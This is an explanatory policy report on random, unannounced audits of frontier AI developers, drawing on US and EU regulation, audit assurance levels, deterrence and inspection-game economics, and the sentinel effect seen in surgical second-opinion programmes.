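# Random, unannounced audits of AI developers and their effect on release decisions

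## Release decisions, audits, and how AI developers are audited now

In a random, unannounced audit of an AI developer, an outside auditor picks one of the company's releases at random and examines it without warning. Tax authorities, health insurers and pollution inspectors use similar checks, reasoning that anyone who might be checked on any occasion will take more care on every occasion. The hope is that an AI developer would likewise prepare each model launch as though it might later be audited, including the many launches that never are. There is no known published test of such a scheme on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, so the case for it relies on evidence from other fields and on how AI companies are audited today.

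### A month before launch

A release decision is a choice about whether, when and with what safeguards to make a model available, either to the public or inside the company. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in four weeks, and a rival is about to launch its own. The developer's published safety policy commits it to testing whether the model can help someone break into computer networks, but the test will take seven weeks. The developer could launch on schedule with the test unfinished, or delay the launch. It could release the model only to a few vetted customers, or let only its own engineers use it. It could also add safeguards, such as a second program that blocks requests about hacking, and rely on those until the results come in.

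An auditor who arrives half a year later can reconstruct much of that month. The safety policy shows what the company promised, and the test logs show when the team started and finished. Release checklists and records of internal warnings show who signed off and what they knew. The auditor can compare the company's public account of the test with the logs and check that the model on sale is the one the team tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than twenty organisations, counts most of these records among the evidence an auditor should see. It also says that safety teams inside a company can come under pressure, as in the example, to narrow their work or sign off early to meet the launch date.

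Internal use is the hardest of these choices for outsiders to check, because it gives them no product to test. If audits covered only public launches, a developer could respond by shifting risky conduct to internal use. Researchers who study enforcement call this displacement.

### What an audit is, and how it could work on releases nobody checks

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a standard, using non-public information. Probing a public chatbot without inside information is useful, but it is not an audit in this sense. A sampled audit covers only some releases or claims, picked by chance. In an unannounced audit, the developer does not learn the target or the time in advance. An audit can have either feature without the other. A regulator could pick a release by lot and then give the company six weeks' notice, or it could arrive without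 warning at a company it chose because of a tip.

Random sampling is useful even apart from its effect on incentives. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and copies with fewer restrictions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds the flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Sampling from the developer's list of releases guards against this if the list is complete.

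Audits can affect outcomes in three ways. The simplest is correction, where the auditor finds a fault and the developer fixes it. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before launch and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Audits also inform other people, such as an insurer setting a premium or a ministry choosing a supplier, who can act on a finding even if the developer does nothing. The third way is deterrence, where a party avoids committing a violation because it expects that someone might catch and sanction it. This report is concerned with deterrence, which is the only way an audit can improve a release that the auditor never sees.

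Medicine has a related term, the sentinel effect, for the change in decision-makers' own choices because someone will or may review them, apart from any decisions the reviewer overturns. Brundage and colleagues write that anticipating independent review may similarly encourage AI developers to invest in stronger safeguards earlier, but they give no measurements to support this.

Whether audits deter violations depends on several quantities. The audit rate is the true probability that a given release or claim is audited. The perceived audit rate is the probability the developer believes it faces, which can be higher or lower. The detection rate is the probability that an audit finds an existing violation. The sanction is everything the developer loses when a violation is found, including fines, delay and damage to its reputation.

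### The rules in the United States

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, does not require developers to undergo audits. With each new model, a developer must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but it may lawfully report that they took no part. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a false statement about it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

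If the framework in the launch example promised the hacking test, skipping it would break the law, but no outsider would check. The state would depend on the company's own reports or on an employee willing to use the law's whistleblower protections. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Under the statute, those bodies get documents to read but have no auditors to send. SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

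Two further California laws, from September 2026, regulate auditors instead of developers. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws after January 1, 2029, and bars registered auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations. Neither law requires a developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, though a developer that did could cite the audit if sued over harm from its model. The software trade group BSA welcomed late amendments that made clear developers have no such duty. That could still change, as an executive order of September 18 moved deadlines for the new system up into 2027 and asked for expert advice, by November 16, on whether such organisations should verify frontier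 companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's scheme and adds a compulsory audit. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses internal controls and reports any material deviation along with the company's explanation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no equivalent to the audit requirement.

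The Illinois audit covers release decisions. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. The Act leaves the method to accepted auditing standards, and an auditor may examine only a few of a year's releases. Which releases are checked may therefore be partly a matter of chance, but the Act does not require the auditor to choose them at random or to keep the choice from the developer beforehand.

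New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, resembles the California law in requiring published frameworks and incident reports but no audit. Hochul's office put the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. American legislators are willing to order AI audits for other purposes. California's SB 1119 now subjects operators of companion chatbots to independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

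### Europe's powers and the White House accord

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage outside evaluators. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also lets the European Commission itself evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission may do so when the provider's documents do not establish whether a model complies, or when there is a systemic risk to investigate, and it may appoint independent experts to help. Its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline, so the provider knows about the evaluation in advance. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that maximum is far higher than any in the American laws.

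Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord carries no fines. President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

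| Arrangement | Who faces an audit | How often | Notice | Who selects | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | No requirement | Not applicable | The developer, if it uses any | $1 million per violation of the law's other duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that volunteer | As the developer decides | The developer commissions the audit | The developer | None for declining an audit; auditors can lose their registration |
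| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | The developer commissions the audit | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No requirement | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 million, then $3 million, for violations of the law's other duties |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | No fixed interval | Request with reasons and a deadline | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
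| White House accord | The six signatories | Press accounts give no interval | Press accounts give no rule | Press accounts give no rule | None; the accord is voluntary |

None of the laws in the table selects AI developers or their releases at random or makes unannounced visits routine, and press accounts of the accord mention neither practice. The closest equivalent is a reserve power in the EU, where product-safety law lets inspectors visit premises unannounced. The AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the same powers over an AI system when one company built both the system and its underlying model. These powers do not include random selection. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to cooperate with official inspections, but it is not established whether regulators choose companies at random or arrive without warning.

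In present practice, short notice is mostly a problem for the evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its launch and then received four, as NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also tests models, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Developers therefore know exactly which release the outsiders will look at and when, and they largely set the terms. Nor is there agreement on what the outsiders should do with their days. No standard yet exists for a rigorous audit, writes Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

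### How much an auditor takes on trust

A company that skips a test may also lie about it, and audits differ greatly in whether they could detect the lie. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor accepts without checking.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It sends the model prompts, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. The team largely accepts the company's statements without checking them and cannot detect intentional concealment. In the launch example, it might notice that the release file lacks a test report, but it would probably miss that a report was backdated. The authors very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI.

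An AAL-2 audit takes months and rests mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records and interview staff across departments to learn how the company actually makes decisions. One of the paper's sample conclusions at this level is that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment, which is the point in question in the example. AAL-2 can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the areas sampled represent the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. The paper estimates a cost of $1 million or more per audit and calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. The Illinois audit seems closest to AAL-2, although the Act sets no minimum depth or length.

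Under AAL-3, auditors work with a company for years, with full access to its models and authority to investigate anything. They review training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as these happen. According to the paper, such auditors should catch most concealment, assuming that the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that corrupted the monitoring could therefore still escape detection.

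Only AAL-4 assumes that a rich and determined company will exploit every opportunity to cheat. Its methods include logs that reveal tampering, physical tests of computer chips, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, bounties for whistleblowers and "regular unannounced inspections". Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and AAL-4 is infeasible, but that AAL-4 could become feasible in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon.

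The scheme introduces unannounced visits only at its most expensive level, as a defence against developers who lie, but they could be used at lower levels too. An assurance level describes how deeply the auditor looks, which largely determines the detection rate. It doesn't specify how many releases are audited, who picks them or what the developer knows beforehand. A regulator with money for five AAL-2 audits a year could use them all for scheduled audits of the best-known products. It could instead pick five releases at random from the whole industry and phone each developer on the morning the audit starts, and random selection would need no new hardware. But surprise alone can't make up for a shallow audit. If the auditor believes whatever the release file contains, a developer can protect itself by keeping a tidy file for every release, whether or not anyone ran the tests.

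## Deterrence: when the chance of an audit outweighs the gain from an unsafe release

A developer that would profit from skipping a safety test may still run it if it could lose more by skipping it. Random audits can create that risk, but only if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss is at least as large as the gain. The economist Gary Becker made the general argument for offences of every kind in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources, so a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment makes the offence less attractive.

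### The deterrence condition

Take the developer in the launch example, whose hacking test would finish three weeks after the planned launch date. Suppose that launching on time without the result would earn it $200 million more than waiting. Call this gain B, the audit rate p, the detection rate d and the sanction F. If the audit comes after the release, the developer keeps B in any case and loses F only if the auditor picks that release and also finds the violation. The chance of both is p × d. For a developer that cares only about its average profit, the violation does not pay if

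p × d × F ≥ B.

Becker used a single probability of conviction where this formula has p × d. Separating p and d is useful for AI audits because an auditor can check many releases superficially or a few in depth.

An audit can also come before the release and stop it. A developer that the auditor catches then loses the gain as well as the sanction, so the condition becomes

p × d × (F + B) ≥ B.

If there is no sanction beyond the block, F is zero and the condition reduces to p × d ≥ 1, which requires the auditor to check every release and never miss a violation. Auditing only a sample of releases therefore cannot deter violations if the auditor can only block releases, because a developer that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had complied. The block still protects the public from the releases it stops.

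Blocks often cost the developer something extra, though. If the developer never started its seven-week test, an auditor who stops the launch on the day delays it by seven weeks instead of three. At the same value per week, the four additional weeks cost about $267 million, which is a sanction even without a fine. With a detection rate of 0.7, the threat of such a block would deter the developer once the audit rate reached about 0.61. It would not deter a developer that had started the test on time and planned to launch before the test finished.

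A permanent ban would be a much stronger deterrent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a similar threat in a mathematical model of people applying to an institution such as a lender. The lender scores applicants with a formula, and applicants can either earn a better score or fake one. In the paper's running example, approval is worth 1 to the applicant, earning a credential costs 0.6, and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. An applicant caught faking loses the approval and pays a penalty, for a total loss of 2. The expected loss from being caught therefore equals the saving when the chance of detection is 20%. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 0.1 and the applicant fakes, while at 40% it is 0.8 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

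Even without the penalty, a 40% chance of losing the approval would be enough in this example, because the applicant would lose everything an honest application would have gained. The same would be true of an AI release if failing an audit permanently blocked it. For a model worth $2 billion to its developer, with the same $200 million gain from skipping the test, an audit rate of about 0.14 would be a sufficient deterrent without any fine. No law in force permanently blocks a release for failing an audit.

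### What present fines could deter

If auditors find 70% of the violations in the releases they check, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter an unsafe release, however often audits happen. Even if auditors examined every release, the developer would expect to lose $700,000 and gain $200 million. The state would have to prove about 286 separate violations in the same release to offset that gain. Illinois's $3 million penalty for repeat violations hardly changes the result.

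For a company with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the European maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. A fine of that size deters an unsafe release if the audit rate is at least about 0.24, or 0.20 if the audit also blocks the release. The table gives the total sanction needed at other audit rates, assuming the same $200 million gain and 70% detection rate.

| Audit rate | Sanction needed if the audit follows release | Sanction needed if the audit also blocks release |
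|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.7 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 10% | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | $571 million | $371 million |
| 100% | $286 million | $86 million |

Besides paying a fine, a developer that does badly in an audit may lose a government contract or a group of large customers. That could cost it far more than $1 million, so California's law could deter more than the fine alone would. But nobody has measured how much business an AI developer would lose after a failed audit, and the loss would have to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars to matter in this example.

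The European figures also assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If companies expect half of it, the necessary audit rate doubles to 0.48. Fines are also smaller for smaller companies. Below a turnover of about $9.5 billion, a 3% fine is too small to cancel a $200 million gain even if auditors check every release, unless they can also block it. A uniform audit rate will therefore tend to deter only the companies with the most to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove the equivalent result for applicants who differ in how much detection would hurt them. They add that some remaining cheating doesn't show that the audits have failed, since deterring the last few cheats can cost more than it is worth.

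Shallow audits weaken all of these results. If an audit at AAL-1, the shallowest level, caught only a tenth of violations, the $1.2 billion fine would not deter violations at any audit rate.

### When the auditor also chooses

So far the audit rate has been fixed. In practice, the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile, and that decision depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms control in the 1960s.

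Suppose an audit costs the auditor c = $2 million, and catching a violation is worth G = $20 million to it, in credit or in harm prevented. If the auditor never audits, the developer always violates. Auditing then becomes worthwhile, because each audit has a 70% chance of catching a violation and so brings in $14 million on average. But if the auditor always audits, the developer always complies, and every audit wastes $2 million. The auditor then stops, and the developer violates again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains that in games of this type, because of these circular preferences, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random.

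Each side's rate must leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. If v is the share of releases with a violation, the auditor is indifferent when the expected value of an audit equals its cost:

v × d × G = c, so v = c / (d × G).

With these numbers, v is 2 / 14, or about 14%. The developer is indifferent when p × d × F = B, or p = B / (d × F). With the $1.2 billion fine, p is about 24%.

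The fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. If the legislature doubles it to $2.4 billion, the auditor can deter the developer with half as many audits, so the audit rate falls to 12% and the violation rate stays at 14%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the general pattern, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. To reduce violations, the legislature would have to change the auditor's incentives. Halving the cost of an audit to $1 million would lower the violation rate to 7%, and getting the auditor to value each catch at $200 million would instead lower it to 1.4%. But an audit that costs $500,000 and catches only a tenth of violations would raise the violation rate to 25%.

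The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). In a paper on corruption, Spengler attributes Tsebelis's disagreement with Becker to different assumptions about what sets the chance of detection. Becker's conclusions hold if that chance is fixed from outside, and Tsebelis's follow if an inspector chooses it in response to the offender. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same kind of equilibrium when one AI model checks another's work during training.

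Some evidence suggests that people do not behave as the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran two laboratory experiments and concluded that punishment deters because people reason only so far about what the other side will do. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs in Tsebelis's game from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. A large AI company with specialist lawyers may reason further ahead than a volunteer in a laboratory, so Rauhut and Junker's finding may be a weak guide to its behavior. The risk that auditors will slacken once fines rise, or once companies appear to comply, is therefore worth taking seriously.

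### Fixing the audit rate in advance

The auditor can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate. Suppose a law requires audits of 25% of releases, chosen by public lottery. A violation then costs the developer an average of 0.25 × 0.7 × $1.2 billion, or $210 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain, so the developer complies every time. Without the commitment, compliance would break down, because an auditor who expects it would rather skip the audit and save the $2 million, and the developer knows this.

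| Per 100 releases | Audits | Violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor decides each time, fine of $1.2 billion | 24 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Auditor decides each time, fine of $2.4 billion | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Auditor committed to a 25% rate, fine of $1.2 billion | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The committed auditor does almost as much work as the first one, and the violations disappear. The idea goes back to *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966), which lets the inspector announce a random strategy in advance. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break that promise. Von Stengel extends the result to an inspectee who may violate several times, and suggests randomizing with a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds outsiders can verify.

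Von Stengel's model also shows a weakness of fixed quotas. The inspector has a set number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the inspectee can count them. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the inspectee complies while inspections remain, but is free to violate in every period after they run out. An AI auditor with funds for exactly five audits a year would face the same problem if developers learned in August that it had used the fifth. Drawing lots separately for each release avoids this, because developers can't use past audits to predict the next draw, but it makes the auditor's workload uneven. With 20 releases a year and a 25% chance of auditing each one, the auditor would do five audits a year on average, but the number would usually vary between two and eight.

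A regulator could find it harder to keep a promise of random audits than to make one. A programme that works perfectly spends $50 million on 25 audits and finds nothing, which makes its budget easy to cut. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) discusses why regulators may fail to keep such commitments. Courts find it particularly hard to verify that someone has broken a promise to act at random, and political pressure can make a regulator abandon a policy that was sensible when adopted. A regulator that deals with many companies may be able to rely on its reputation instead. In Ahmadzadeh's model, random inspection is valuable to the regulator only if it can commit both to its inspections and to the standards it sets afterwards. With less commitment, it does best with predictable inspections. However, the model has no fines, and random inspection works there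 partly by rewarding honest firms with looser standards, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a system with large penalties. Drawing the releases to be audited in public would make a broken promise easier to detect, since anyone could compare the releases drawn with the audits carried out.

Paying auditors for what they find could weaken deterrence. Illinois bans such fees, but a regulator may still judge an auditor by how many violations it finds. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, considers an authority that sees how many offenders its agent catches but not how hard the agent looks. A heavier expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get from the agent. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that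 stronger incentives to enforce can increase violations when the inspector moves first. For random audits of AI developers, it seems safer to pay auditors for completing the audits that the lottery selects, and to check the quality of those audits separately.

Commitment also gives up some flexibility. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach compare an enforcer that commits in advance with one that waits and matches its effort to the violations that occur, in cases where enforcement can repair some of the harm. An AI regulator could keep some commitment and some flexibility by holding a separate budget for tips and incidents and leaving the audit lottery unchanged.

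### Whether AI developers fit the theory

These calculations treat a developer as a single person weighing gains against losses, but few release decisions look like that to the people making them. Becker did not think his theory required it. He said his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor lightning-fast calculation. It requires only that people respond, on the whole, when costs and benefits change. A company that already estimates what a three-week delay would cost probably fits the theory better than most burglars do, though it may still badly misjudge the chance of an audit.

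A more serious difficulty is that the people who decide on a release may not bear the fine. Suppose that an executive will earn a $2 million bonus for launching on time, while shareholders would bear any fine. A fine large enough to deter the company could still leave the executive's incentives unchanged. At an audit rate of 25% and a detection rate of 70%, the chance of getting caught is 17.5%, so the executive would have to risk losing about $11.4 million, or 5.7 times the bonus, for the expected loss to equal the bonus. Few bonus clawbacks would reach that, though dismissal might. Boards can shift the risk to executives by making named executives certify each release and by recovering pay after a failed audit. Whether they do so depends on the fine being large enough to get the board's attention.

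Many violations will be mistakes. An engineer may run the wrong version of a test, or a team may forget to repeat it after changing the model. Fines can't deter the mistakes themselves, but they can give companies a reason to check their work more carefully. Suppose a release checklist costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accidental violation from 10% to 2%. With 25% audits and a $1.2 billion fine, the checklist saves the developer $16.8 million in expected sanctions, which is more than it costs. With a $1 million fine, it saves only $14,000. Sanctions too small to deter deliberate violations are therefore likely to be too small to justify spending much on preventing accidental ones.

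Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn 5% of the compliant releases they check, a developer that runs every test still risks the fine, so it gains less from complying. In the example, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from about 24% to 26%, so the committed rate of 25% no longer deters. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that once audits are frequent enough to stop cheating, more of them only harm honest applicants, and at very high rates qualified people stop applying. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that withholds a safe model because it doesn't trust the auditor.

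The theory also assumes that everyone can tell what a violation is. A promise of "appropriate testing" in a developer's own safety framework is hard to break. If half of an auditor's findings fail on appeal because the wording is vague, the effective detection rate drops from 0.7 to 0.35 and the necessary audit rate doubles. Heavy sanctions for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to write a vaguer one. Specific release gates, such as a named test that must finish before launch, would help more than a higher fine. The gates would also have to cover the other violations a developer could switch to. In the applicants' model, deterring someone who can fake several different claims requires checking all of them often enough, because otherwise the person switches to the easiest claim left to fake.

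Competition could defeat the scheme if the first company to launch wins most of a market. Even if every release is audited, a $1.2 billion fine with a 70% detection rate offsets a gain of at most $840 million. If skipping the test were worth $2 billion, the fine alone would never deter, and a fine combined with a block would need an audit rate of 89%. Legislators could tie the fine to the gain instead of to turnover. At a 25% audit rate, a fine of 5.7 times the gain would deter a gain of any size, provided that someone can estimate the gain and the company can pay the fine.

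The gain from an unsafe release depends partly on what rivals do, and audits affect them too. Suppose that launching early is worth $200 million if the rival waits for its own tests and $1 billion if the rival rushes. Under the committed 25% scheme, rushing carries an expected loss of $210 million, so both companies comply if each expects the other to, but both rush despite the fine if each expects the other to rush. An audit regime could help by giving companies grounds to believe that their rivals will wait, but it would have to cover all the serious competitors. Companies would still face much of the pressure to rush if a rival were in a country without audits.

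### Frequent audits or heavy fines

Deterrence depends on the audit rate multiplied by the sanction, so doubling either has the same effect on a developer that cares only about its average payoff. Audits are expensive, while fines cost the state very little. The cheapest policy would therefore be to audit almost no developers and impose ruinous fines on those that fail. Becker reached this conclusion both for offenders who are indifferent to risk and for those who dislike it.

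The evidence on crime in Becker's essay suggests that offenders respond to more than the average punishment. People with experience of the courts commonly held that a change in the chance of punishment matters more than a change in its severity. Becker also cites statistical work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven felonies in American states, which found that both mattered and that the probability of conviction usually mattered more. In the theory, this means that offenders like risk. A punishment twice as heavy but half as likely is the same on average but more of a gamble, and people who enjoy gambles will mind it less.

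*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) notes that many field studies did not find less crime where punishments were higher. It offers an explanation based on the inspection game, in which heavier punishment may have led inspectors to relax, and perhaps offenders would have responded to it otherwise. If so, a binding audit rate would let heavier punishments work again, whereas if the reason is that offenders like risk, the authorities should catch more of them.

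These felony estimates concern robbery, burglary and similar crimes by individuals, but companies may weigh risk differently. Shareholders who own many companies have little reason to fear a gamble by one of them, so their response may depend roughly on the audit rate multiplied by the fine. An executive whose career depends on one company might fear a ruinous fine more than a string of small ones. A start-up close to failure has the opposite incentive, because it can't lose more than it has. If it owns $500 million in assets, a $1.2 billion fine is in effect a $500 million one, and the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 24% to 57%. More frequent audits can still deter such a company when larger fines can't.

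Auditors can also wrongly accuse a developer. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an institution that ignores the harm of false accusations sets the heaviest penalty allowed and checks as little as possible, while a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less. The planner's best penalty does not depend on the gain from cheating, so when that gain rises, the planner checks more often and keeps the penalty the same. If a race doubled the gain in the launch example to $400 million, a regulator following that rule would keep the fine at $1.2 billion and raise the audit rate to about 48%.

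## The sentinel effect in mandatory second-opinion programmes

The deterrence condition gives the size of threat that should change a decision, but not how people respond to a real threat. Some evidence on that comes from surgeons. In 1972 a programme in New York began sending patients to a second surgeon when their own had recommended an elective (non-emergency) operation. Eugene McCarthy, a doctor at New York Hospital and Cornell, ran it with a benefit fund managed jointly by a union and employers. Other insurers copied the idea, and many made the second opinion compulsory. In testimony printed in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), McCarthy estimated that 15 to 20 million Americans had a compulsory programme in their health plan.

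Evaluators found that surgery in some of these plans fell much more than the second surgeons' objections could explain. *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, attributes the difference to the sentinel effect, in which surgeons recommended fewer operations because they expected a review.

### What denial rates miss

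Suppose surgeons in a health plan perform 1,000 elective operations a year. The plan starts requiring second opinions, and the surgeons now propose only 850. Thirty of the 850 patients find the extra appointment too much trouble and give up on the operation. Consultants see the other 820 and disagree with the surgeon in 60 cases, and 40 of those 60 patients decide against surgery. The surgeons perform 780 operations, 220 fewer than before.

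The sentinel effect is the 150 operations that surgeons no longer propose. The 40 operations that patients refused on a consultant's advice are the direct effect of the review. The 30 patients who dropped out belong to neither group, because no surgeon changed a decision and no consultant gave an opinion. An evaluator who has only the consultants' files will see 60 disagreements in 820 cases, a denial rate of about 7%, and may decide that the programme does very little, because no file records the 150 operations that surgeons didn't propose.

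*Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) examined 5,601 consultations that members of a service workers' union had in 1993 and 1994. The consultants did not confirm the need for surgery in 490 cases, or 9%. Insurance claims for the next two years showed no operation for 62% of those 490 patients, or about 304 people. The second opinions therefore directly prevented surgery in about 5% of all consultations, and perhaps less, since some of the 304 might have changed their minds anyway. The study can't show how many operations the union's surgeons had stopped proposing because they expected a second opinion.

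A low denial rate can also mean that the reviewers are too lenient. In 1984 new groups of doctors called peer review organisations began to review every pacemaker operation under Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme for older people. They rejected 333 of the first 22,428, or 1.5%. Two years earlier, the Senate Special Committee on Aging had estimated that 30% to 50% of pacemaker implants were unnecessary. The rejection rate might have been low because doctors had stopped proposing doubtful operations. But some of the cardiologists who had drawn up stricter criteria believed that up to a third of implants were still unnecessary, which suggests that the official criteria let too many through. If an AI auditor passed 98% of releases, the public could not tell from that figure alone whether developers had stopped proposing doubtful releases or the auditor was too lenient.

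The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* compares the 14 state programmes that existed in 1990 under Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. In the eight states with recent figures, second surgeons did not confirm an average of 4.9% of proposed operations, ranging from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan. The three states with the lowest rates were those that refused to pay for an operation if the second surgeon disagreed. Surgeons there may have proposed fewer doubtful operations because they stood to lose the fee. Second surgeons may also have been reluctant to deny a patient treatment. Oregon required a second opinion for every elective inpatient operation, including many that nobody would dispute, which would lower its rate even if surgeons' behaviour did not change.

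Doctors may also take more care because they know researchers are studying them. That change should fade when the study ends, whereas a sentinel effect should continue for as long as the review does. Researchers can separate the two by also studying a group of doctors whose decisions nobody reviews. Almost none of the early studies had such a group.

### The before-and-after studies

McCarthy's figures don't establish that compulsory second-opinion programmes had a sentinel effect. He told the Senate committee that companies starting such a programme saw an effect of 10% to 18%, measured as the drop in surgical claims from the level before the programme. That drop includes the operations that the second opinions stopped. In his data from more than 50,000 consultations over 14 years, consultants did not confirm 14% to 18% of proposals in compulsory programmes, and between two-thirds and almost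 80% of those patients never had the operation. Multiplying these rates gives a direct effect of 9% to 14%, which could account for most or all of the drop. Depending on which ends of the ranges go together, surgeons may have proposed anywhere from 10% fewer operations than before to 5% more.

The case from Massachusetts is much stronger. In the mid-1970s, the state's Medicaid programme began requiring second opinions for eight operations, including hysterectomy, tonsillectomy and gall bladder removal. If the second surgeon disagreed, the patient had to see a third. Medicaid would then pay if the patient still wanted the operation, even if the second and third surgeons had both advised against it.

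Abt Associates, a research firm, evaluated the programme for the federal government in the early 1980s. About 3% of participants decided against surgery after a second surgeon disagreed. Another 1.3% chose surgery only because of the programme, so the net direct effect was a reduction of 1.7%. Yet the rate of surgery for the eight operations was 23.8% lower during the programme than before it. James Scott, of the agency that ran Medicare, told the senators that more than 90% of the reduction was a sentinel effect. The HHS Office of Inspector General puts the total fall at 20%, and the direct effect would still be less than a tenth of that.

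Abt did not observe surgeons changing their minds, though. The sentinel effect in this calculation is the total effect minus the direct effect, so it includes anything else that reduced surgery at the time. Some patients may have dropped out when they learned that they needed another appointment. Some surgeons may have described operations as emergencies or stopped taking Medicaid patients. The Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care* (1989) warns that other changes in medicine, including a shift towards outpatient treatment, were affecting the use of hospitals while insurers were introducing reviews.

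A general decline in surgery is unlikely to be the explanation. McCarthy's national figures show about 9,540 inpatient operations per 100,000 people in 1976 and 9,700 in 1978, so surgery as a whole was rising slightly when the Massachusetts programme was new. The eight operations on the state's list could still have been declining anyway, and a comparison with a similar state without a programme would have shown whether they were.

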